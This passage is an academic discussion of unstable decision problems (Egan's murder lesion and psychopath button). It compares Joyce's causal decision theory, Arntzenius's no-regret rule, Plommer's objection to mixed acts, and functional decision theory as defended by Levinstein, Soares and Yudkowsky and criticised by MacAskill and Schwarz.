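At equilibrium, shooting and refraining are both worth 0. Joyce concludes that Mary may shoot, refrain, or perform any mixed act (leaving the choice to a chance device with set probabilities). Egan claimed that CDT requires her to shoot, but on Joyce's account it only permits her to.

Mary will regret whichever act she chooses, since neither is ratifiable. Joyce argues that foreseen regret counts against an act only if it lowers the act's present value. If an expert warns you that you will regret eating an extremely hot pepper, the warning is a good reason not to eat it, because it makes you expect eating it to be worse than leaving it.

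Mary's foreseen regrets don't have this effect. She will value shooting at −16.7 if she decides to shoot and at 7.9 if she decides to refrain. Her credences in these decisions are 9/28 and 19/28, so they contribute about −5.4 and 5.4, which cancel. The present value of 0 therefore already reflects what she would learn by deciding. She also doesn't know that her regret would be warranted. Shooting is a mistake only if she has the lesion (a 25% chance), and refraining only if she lacks it. The first mistake would leave her worse off by 30 and the second by 10, so the expected loss is 7.5 either way.

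An evidentialist will ask why Mary, when she evaluates shooting, should give any weight to what she would believe if she refrained. Joyce answers that EDT has Mary evaluate shooting as if she were certain to shoot and refraining as if she were certain to refrain. At least one of those assumptions conflicts with what she believes, and he thinks she should judge both acts by the same beliefs.

The equilibrium also answers Ahmed's argument from transitivity, as Schwarz explains in *CDT for reflective agents*. The argument depends on the assumption that an act has the same value whatever the alternatives are. If Mary has to fire either the rifle or the pistol, she becomes certain that she will fire the rifle, her credence in the lesion rises to 2/3, and the rifle is worth −16.7. If she can either fire the rifle or refrain, her credence in the lesion ends at 0.25 and the rifle is worth 0. She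 can therefore prefer the rifle to the pistol in the first choice without having to prefer it to refraining in the second. If all three options are available, she rules out the pistol and remains undecided between the other two.

### Joyce on the intuition against shooting

Many people think that Mary mustn't shoot, so they reject any theory that permits it. Joyce gives this intuition little weight. He cites decades of psychological research showing that people make systematic errors about choices and often stand by those errors on reflection. For example, they care more about gains and losses relative to the status quo than about how well off they end up, and they sometimes reverse their preferences when someone describes the same options differently. In the murder lesion, refraining looks like the status quo and shooting looks like a gamble.

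To test this explanation, Joyce redescribes the case. Life in your country is good, which is worth 0, but Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people, which would be worth −10. You can prevent the murders by killing him. If you shoot and miss, he will kill the ten and also make life terrible for everyone else, which is worth −40. Every payoff is 10 lower than before, so the differences between them are the same. Joyce asks whether you are comfortable letting the ten die, given that a third of all shooters lack the lesion, and reports that some people aren't.

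He also suspects that people don't really accept the initial credence of 20%. They confuse Mary's chance of having the lesion with her chance of having it given that she shoots, and when they can't tell what the right figure is, they choose the safe option.

The new description shows that wording can influence the intuition, but it is weak evidence that the intuition is a mistake. Joyce offers no survey, and a story about ten murders may make readers feel a duty to rescue that the payoffs don't capture. Armendt favours a different explanation, that people stop deliberating after one step. They imagine Mary leaning towards shooting, infer that she has the lesion, and don't consider what she would believe if she then leaned towards refraining.

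A third possibility is that people are averse to risk and are right to be. Solomon argues that a risk-averse version of CDT can favour playing safe in several unstable decisions. In the running example, a risk-averse Mary would prefer refraining at a credence of 0.25, so she would be indifferent at a lower credence. Moderate risk aversion would make her less inclined to shoot but would not remove the instability. Refraining would become ratifiable only if she were unwilling to shoot even at a credence of 1/19, when shooting has an expected value of 7.9.

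### Arntzenius's rule against regret

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) had already used Skyrms's model to deal with Egan's cases, but he thought they revealed a real fault in CDT. He starts from the maxim that rational people shouldn't be able to foresee that they will regret their decisions. The maxim is named after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing.

Arntzenius applies it to a version of the button case. Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it would be 0.9 if he pressed and 0 if he didn't. Killing the psychopaths is worth 10 if he isn't one and −100 if he is. Pressing is worth 8.9 at first, but its value falls to −89 as soon as Johnny decides to press. Arntzenius has no strong intuition about what Johnny should do and can imagine a causal decision theorist telling him to press. He objects that Johnny will regret either decision.

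Support for the maxim comes from the idea that you should trust people who know more than you do. If a friend shares your values and starting beliefs but has learned something he can't tell you, you should follow his advice. Your future self is like that friend, so the value you assign to an act now should match the value you expect to assign to it after learning more. Joyce accepts this principle but denies that it supports the maxim. At equilibrium, the values Mary might later assign to shooting average out to the value she assigns to it now, so she satisfies the principle even though she will regret either act.

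Arntzenius amends CDT by requiring a rational person to be in deliberational equilibrium when she finishes deliberating. Johnny's payoffs imply that he should end with a credence of 1/11 that he is a psychopath and 10/99 that he will press. Joyce thinks the amendment is unnecessary, because an agent who follows *Full Information* will reach equilibrium anyway.

Arntzenius and Joyce also disagree about what the theory evaluates. Joyce thinks it evaluates acts and permits all of them at equilibrium. Arntzenius tentatively proposes that it should evaluate only the agent's credences about what she will do. On this proposal, Mary should end with a credence of 9/28 that she will shoot, but the theory does not evaluate whether she then shoots or refrains. He admits this is odd. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, consider it unattractive because we want decision theory to guide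 our actions.

Ahmed asks how Johnny could be about 90% confident that he won't press if he is indifferent between pressing and not pressing. Johnny seems to have given up his agency. Schwarz replies that people can settle on one of two equally good options and then be confident that they will take it. He also suggests that Johnny may have reduced agency. If Johnny can't rationally decide on either act, some process below conscious reasoning has to choose for him, and he controls only the probabilities.

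Another difficulty is that indecision can itself be harmful. Schwarz imagines that Death predicts your destination correctly only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister will kill you at once if you end up unsure where to go. It seems better to commit to a city, although neither choice is ratifiable. Arntzenius sets such cases aside because they require a predictor who reacts differently to certainty and to the slightest doubt, which he thinks the laws of physics probably rule out.

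Anyone who wants steadier advice needs a different theory and has to give something up to get it. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) extended Simon Huttegger's theory of deliberation, which reconciles EDT and CDT in Newcomb problems, and found that under plausible assumptions it gives no resolute answer in unstable decisions. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that no plausible stable theory satisfies Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, the principle is that if you would prefer one option to another whether or not some claim is true, you should prefer it when you don't know whether the claim is true.

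### Plommer's objection to mixed acts

If deciding outright leads to regret, Mary might try leaving the decision to chance. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that this doesn't help. He uses a bet to illustrate that the value of a mixed act isn't always the average of the values of the acts it might lead to.

You are about to adopt two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. An even bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is an even bet that he is a dog. A friend then proposes that you bet Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and bet Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. Under this rule you are certain to lose, even though each bet is fair by itself.

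Suppose that Mary shoots with probability 9/28, and that shooting is still a sign of the lesion when it results from a mixed act. The mixed act is then worth

9/28 × (−16.7) + 19/28 × 0 ≈ −5.4.

At equilibrium, shooting outright and refraining outright are both worth 0, so as soon as Mary settles on the mixed act, she will prefer either of those. Plommer proves that every genuinely mixed act is unratifiable in cases like this, as long as the credence in the lesion given each act stays fixed. If he is right, mixed acts don't satisfy Arntzenius's maxim, and Joyce is wrong to say that they are all permissible.

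The objection depends on how Mary randomises. If she rolls a die and always acts on the result, her shooting is no evidence of the lesion and the mixed act is worth 0, as Joyce supposes. But in Joyce's story the lesion strengthens people's nerve. If the result is to shoot, Mary still has to bring herself to pull the trigger, and she is more likely to manage it if she has the lesion. Shooting could therefore still be correlated with the lesion even if she uses a die.

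Plommer accepts Joyce's equilibrium credences and agrees that Mary may shoot or refrain. But he doesn't see how she could carry out either act. As her finger tightens on the trigger, her credence in shooting rises above 9/28, and refraining starts to look better. Either she keeps her equilibrium credences until it is too late to stop, which he finds implausible, or she goes through with an act she now thinks is worse.

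### Near-perfect correlation

Levinstein and Soares raise a related objection. Suppose almost everyone who shoots has the lesion and almost no one who refrains does, so shooting brings close to −30 and refraining brings 0. They argue that CDT agents at equilibrium still shoot 25% of the time and average −7.5, whereas agents who never shoot get 0. They think it is irrational to do predictably worse.

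They describe the 25% as the probability of shooting however strong the correlation is, but it is actually the equilibrium credence in the lesion. If a is the credence in the lesion given shooting and b is the credence given refraining, the equilibrium credence in shooting is (0.25 − b) / (a − b). This approaches 0.25 as a approaches 1 and b approaches 0, but with a weaker correlation it can be higher or lower. In the running example it is 0.32, and an agent who shot that often would average −5.4. Joyce also doesn't require anyone to shoot at the equilibrium rate, so a causal decision theorist could refrain every time. The remaining objection is that he permits shooting even when the shot will almost certainly miss.

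Joyce anticipated this objection. He replies that although shooters almost always miss, people who refrain almost always pass up an excellent chance to kill Alfred. The two risks still balance at equilibrium, however strong the correlation.

Two-boxers use a similar defence when critics point out that one-boxers end up richer. Arntzenius gives an example in which such comparisons count against EDT. Mary bets repeatedly on baseball games that the Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. EDT favours the Red Sox either way, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. If Mary follows EDT, she therefore always backs the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents per game, while a causal decision theorist backs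 the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

But the defence is weaker for the murder lesion than for Newcomb's problem, because a shooter who misses could have had a payoff of 0 by not shooting. Noonan made the same point about the button.

Joyce's second reply is that people have trouble imagining a free choice alongside such a strong correlation. If the lesion almost determines what Mary does, she may not be making a decision, so no theory of rational decision applies to her. If she does see herself as free, he thinks she should be indifferent. This reply is risky for a causal decision theorist, because a near-perfect predictor can also undermine the sense of free choice in Newcomb's problem, where CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

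## What functional decision theory says about the murder lesion

EDT uses all the evidence that Mary's choice gives about the lesion, CDT uses none of it, and functional decision theory (FDT) uses some. FDT says that an agent should choose the output of her decision procedure that would give the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. Its proponents present it as a solution to unstable decisions, and when they apply it to Joyce's version of the murder lesion, it tells Mary to shoot.

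### Changing the output instead of the act

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which appeared in the Journal of Philosophy in 2020, Levinstein and Soares write CDT and FDT in the same form. Both theories use a graph whose arrows show what influences what. The expression do(X = x) means supposing that X takes the value x, changing whatever lies downstream of X to match, and leaving everything else alone. Write P for the agent's credences, G for her graph, s for a state of the world and u for utility:

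CDT value of act a = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)

FDT value of act a = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

FDT(P, G) is the output of the decision procedure when its inputs are P and G. While a CDT agent supposes that she acts differently, an FDT agent supposes that her reasoning reaches a different conclusion and that anything else that depends on this conclusion changes too. FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem because an accurate prediction depends on what the agent's reasoning concludes. It permits Susan to smoke because her cancer doesn't depend on what her reasoning concludes.

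Ahmed's random coin case shows the appeal of this. Death, a perfect predictor, has already chosen the city where he expects you to be, and survival is worth $1,000. Staying and fleeing are both free, but for $1 you can buy a coin toss that Death can't predict. Wherever you think Death is, on CDT at least one of the cities is worth $500 or more and the coin is worth $499, so if you follow CDT you decline the coin and die. On FDT both cities are worth nothing, because Death's location changes with your output, so you should buy the coin.

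A drawback of functional decision theory (FDT) is that an agent who considers two options has to suppose something mathematically impossible about at least one of them. A procedure with fixed inputs has only one possible output, just as 6288 + 1048 has only one sum. Levinstein and Soares admit that nobody has a full theory of how to make such suppositions.

### Why the lesion looked like a counterexample

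For CDT, the graph of the murder lesion has arrows from the lesion to the act and to the shaking hands. A simple way to make a graph for FDT is to put the decision procedure where the act was. The lesion would then be upstream of the procedure, so supposing that the procedure had a different output would not change the credence in the lesion, and FDT would value shooting exactly as CDT does. That would be awkward for Levinstein and Soares, who think CDT goes wrong in unstable cases because it ignores what depends on the agent's procedure. FDT takes those dependencies into account but would still go wrong in the same way.

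They reply that this graph is inconsistent. Once the credences, utilities and graph are fixed, so is FDT's output, and a lesion can't change it any more than it can change a sum. If people with the lesion shoot more often, the lesion must affect them by some route that bypasses the decision procedure. Joyce doesn't specify that route, so for a functional decision theorist his story is incomplete.

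### A lesion that overrides deliberation

Levinstein and Soares complete it as follows, while stressing that other versions are possible and may have other solutions.

1. As before, 20% of people have the lesion.
2. Everyone is born with one of two kinds of wiring, one for shooting and one for refraining. People with the lesion have the shooting kind with probability x, and people without it have the refraining kind with probability x.
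3. With probability y, the wiring takes over and the person automatically shoots or refrains.
4. With probability 1 − y, the person does whatever FDT recommends.

FDT's output makes no difference to the people whose wiring takes over. Among the rest, 20% have the lesion, as in the whole population. If FDT outputs "shoot" instead of "refrain", the expected gain is therefore

(1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y.

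This is positive unless y is 1, so FDT outputs "shoot". The value of x drops out.

Setting x and y to 0.9 shows what happens to a population of such people:

| | FDT outputs "shoot" | FDT outputs "refrain" |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot and miss (lesion) | 18.2% | 16.2% |
| Shoot and hit (no lesion) | 15.2% | 7.2% |
| Refrain | 66.6% | 76.6% |
| Average payoff | −3.94 | −4.14 |
| Shooters who have the lesion | 54% | 69% |

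Both averages are poor because many people with the lesion shoot regardless of what FDT recommends. Outputting "shoot" improves the average by 0.2, which matches the formula. But the people who shoot still average −11.8, while those who refrain get 0. EDT uses the 54% figure and recommends that Mary refrain.

The model can match Joyce's shooting rates of 80% with the lesion and 10% without it only if FDT outputs "refrain", in which case x = 8/9 and y = 0.9 give exactly those rates. If FDT outputs "shoot", no values work, because y would have to be 1.1. Letting the probability of each kind of wiring differ more freely between the two groups easily fixes this, provided that y is at least 0.9, which means that the wiring decides for at least nine people in ten. FDT's advice stays the same.

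### Is this still Egan's case?

Egan called shooting irrational, but Levinstein and Soares call it the correct behaviour, and within their model they are right. If Mary's reasoning controls what she does, her chance of having the lesion is 20% whatever she decides, and she will probably hit. Most of the misses come from people whose reasoning didn't affect what they did. If Mary shoots because of her reasoning, she doesn't violate Egan's principle, since she shouldn't expect to make things worse.

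However, the model gets this result by removing the connection between the lesion and a considered decision to shoot. The resulting case resembles Joyce's gun that misfires one time in five, which nobody offers as a problem for CDT. Egan describes the lesion as tending to cause murder attempts, which is loose enough to allow this reading. But many people who feel that Mary shouldn't shoot are presumably thinking of a lesion that influences her decision, and the model has no such lesion.

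EDT disagrees and recommends refraining, but only because Mary can't tell whether her wiring has taken over. If she could tell that her deliberation was in control, her credence in the lesion given that she shoots would be 0.2, and EDT would value shooting at 2.

### Would a causal decision theorist agree?

A CDT agent who accepted the same model, with CDT in place of FDT, would also shoot. In the override model, everyone who does the calculation gets the same result, with or without the lesion. Noticing that her calculation favours shooting therefore doesn't raise her credence in the lesion, as it does in Joyce's treatment. Shooting is still worth 2, and she has no reason to waver. Shooting is also ratifiable, as long as the test supposes that she has decided to shoot and not that her finger has already moved.

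So the model gives no case in which FDT does better than CDT. The two theories seem to differ because Levinstein and Soares apply them to different graphs. They keep an arrow directly from the lesion to the act in CDT's graph because, they say, a causal decision theorist may think she can intervene directly on her actions. But CDT is also a fixed procedure once its inputs are given. If a lesion can't change what FDT outputs, it can't change what CDT outputs either, and the same explanation of how the lesion works should be given for both.

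This matters for Levinstein and Soares's objection that CDT agents average −7.5 when shooting and the lesion are almost perfectly correlated, because the override model can produce such a correlation too. With x and y at 0.99, about 93% of shooters have the lesion, and almost no one who refrains does. FDT still outputs "shoot", and the population averages about −5.8, compared with 0 for people who never shoot. Levinstein and Soares excuse this kind of result as coming from factors "outside of FDT's control".

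The excuse is good, because the average would have been 0.02 lower if FDT had output "refrain", and the procedure can't ensure that the agent never shoots. But a CDT agent in that model does the same thing and deserves the same excuse. The −7.5 figure comes from the other graph, in which the agent completely controls her act and the lesion still influences it. By their own argument, no fixed procedure can be in that position unless the lesion alters its inputs. They can compare both theories with people who never shoot, or excuse both, but they have to use the same standard for both.

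In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz, a critic of FDT, argues that whether FDT agents do better depends on how you measure success. The table supports this. The output "shoot" does better than the output "refrain" (−3.94 against −4.14), but people who refrain do better than people who shoot (0 against −11.8). *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that EDT's followers end up best off on average in lesion cases. This doesn't hold here, because a population that followed EDT whenever its wiring allowed would refrain and average −4.14, which is worse than the −3.94 for "shoot".

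### A lesion that changes what people want

Yudkowsky and Soares's original defence of FDT, *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), does not discuss the murder lesion. It cites Egan once, for the claim that CDT does better than EDT in the Smoking Lesion. Its own model of the Smoking Lesion works differently, though, and gives a surprising answer when applied to Mary.

In their model, the lesion makes people enjoy smoking, so people with it have different utilities from people without it. These utilities are inputs to the decision procedure, so there is a separate procedure for each group, and the agent can't tell which one she is running. If she has the lesion, she supposes a change in the output of the procedure for people with the lesion, which controls only their acts. The expected utility of smoking therefore exceeds that of not smoking by her credence that she has the lesion multiplied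 by the value of smoking.

Now suppose that the murder lesion gives people a slight taste for shooting, so that people with the lesion run a different decision procedure from everyone else. Their procedure can lead Mary to shoot only if she has the lesion, in which case she misses. Ignoring the taste itself, outputting "shoot" lowers expected utility by 0.2 × 30 = 6, so this procedure should output "refrain". Everyone else's procedure can lead Mary to shoot only if she lacks the lesion, so outputting "shoot" raises expected utility by 0.8 × 10 = 8, minus a little for any dislike of shooting. According to FDT, then, Mary should refrain if she has the lesion and shoot if she doesn't, even though she doesn't know whether she has it.

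This would be good advice if Mary could follow it, but it makes her choice depend on a fact about her brain that she has no way of knowing. It also reverses the correlation in the story, since FDT's followers would shoot only if they lacked the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They point out that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. The same difficulty affects any murder lesion that works through the agent's preferences, because the correlation can't come from people who all reason as Mary does.

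### The psychopath button

Egan treated Mary and Paul as two instances of one problem, but Levinstein and Soares treat them differently. On the reading they consider most natural, being a psychopath consists in how one would act in various circumstances. Paul's decision procedure determines how he would act, so it also determines whether he is a psychopath. If he supposes that his procedure outputs "press", he must also suppose that he is a psychopath and will die. FDT therefore tells him to refrain. Whether he is a psychopath may have been settled at birth, and pressing wouldn't cause his condition, but it still depends on what he would choose.

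This gives the verdict most people want, for a reason they would recognise, but it depends on a particular view of psychopathy. In a footnote, Levinstein and Soares grant that the override model could also represent the button case, with psychopathy bypassing Paul's reasoning and partly controlling what he does. FDT then recommends pressing instead. With Arntzenius's figures for Johnny, pressing is worth 8.9 whenever his reasoning is in control.

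FDT's sympathisers disagree about the same question. In the forum discussion *How would logical decision theories address the psychopath button?*, one contributor asks what links psychopathy to pressing. If psychopathy impairs people's reasoning, Paul may be unable to follow any advice. If it leads people to press in some other way, pressing as a result of reasoning needn't be a sign of psychopathy. Another contributor thinks Paul should trust the statement that only a psychopath would press, and refrain.

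It is reasonable for the mechanism to matter, because a disposition to choose badly is more closely tied to your choices than a patch of damaged tissue is. But Egan's readers objected to pressing without being told the mechanism, and FDT can endorse their objection only once the mechanism is specified.

### What depends on Mary's procedure?

FDT's recommendation now depends on what counts as depending on the output of a procedure. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), argues that FDT draws a sharp distinction here that doesn't exist in the world. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem, but the argument also applies to Mary's case.

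Suppose the lesion leaves her hands steady, but a guard looks at her brain scan and bends the barrel of her gun if he finds the lesion. His action depends on the lesion and not on her decision procedure, so according to FDT she should shoot. Suppose instead that he uses the scan to work out how she will reason, and bends the barrel if she is going to conclude that she should shoot. His action now depends on her decision procedure, so according to FDT she should not shoot. There could also be guards between these two, who only partly understand what the scan shows about her reasoning. MacAskill finds it implausible that, at some point in this range, a tiny physical change should reverse what it is rational to do.

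One of two replies from FDT's defenders is that bringing in an agent makes no difference by itself. Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor who looks only at eye colour, which happens to be a good guide to how many boxes people take. Her prediction wouldn't change if the agent's procedure had a different output, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. The findings of the guard who merely checks for the lesion wouldn't change either.

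The other reply is that dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the connection without removing it. Suppose Mary has a credence of q that the guard is reading her reasoning accurately, and otherwise expects the usual 20% chance of missing. When her procedure is in control, outputting "shoot" is worth

q × (−30) + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − 32q,

which reaches zero when q is 1/16. The value falls steadily as q rises, and the advice changes where the two options tie, as it does in any theory that compares expected values.

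That answers the complaint about sudden jumps, but it leaves q unexplained. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only where ours doesn't. Whether it computes the same thing as ours depends on what the sign means to its users. In Mary's case, it is unclear where her procedure stops. Levinstein and Soares count the wiring, which sometimes defers to FDT, as part of her "actual decision algorithm", yet they have her suppose a change only in the FDT part. If she supposed a change in the output of the whole shooting algorithm, the answer would be different. With x at 0.9, 18% of people have both that algorithm and the lesion, and 8% have only the algorithm. Having it output "shoot" instead of "refrain" would change the average by 0.18 × (−30) + 0.08 × 10 = −4.6.

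One might try to avoid impossible suppositions by asking what Mary would expect if she learned that her algorithm outputs "shoot". *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* objects that this makes FDT a variant of EDT, which would again treat smoking as bad news. This approach causes no problem in the override model, because learning what FDT outputs is no evidence about the lesion. It fails if the lesion affects which algorithm people run and they learn what that algorithm outputs.

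Schwarz doubts that the official version does any better. In mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If Mary supposes that a function has an output it can't have, ordinary logic lets her infer that she has the lesion, that she lacks it, or both. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. They also concede that discovering what depends on a procedure, from observation and experiment, is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In the murder lesion, whoever draws the graph has already decided what depends on the procedure.

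Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill's critique, defends this way of proceeding. He thinks a decision problem should include a definite account of how agents come to be in it, so that you can judge a policy by the results you would expect from it before the problem begins. By that standard, Mary should shoot in the override model and refrain if the guard predicts her reasoning. On his view, Egan's story is not yet a decision problem, because it describes a correlation without specifying the mechanism. That is a lot to demand, because people often have to make a choice when they know that an option is a bad sign but nobody can yet tell them why.
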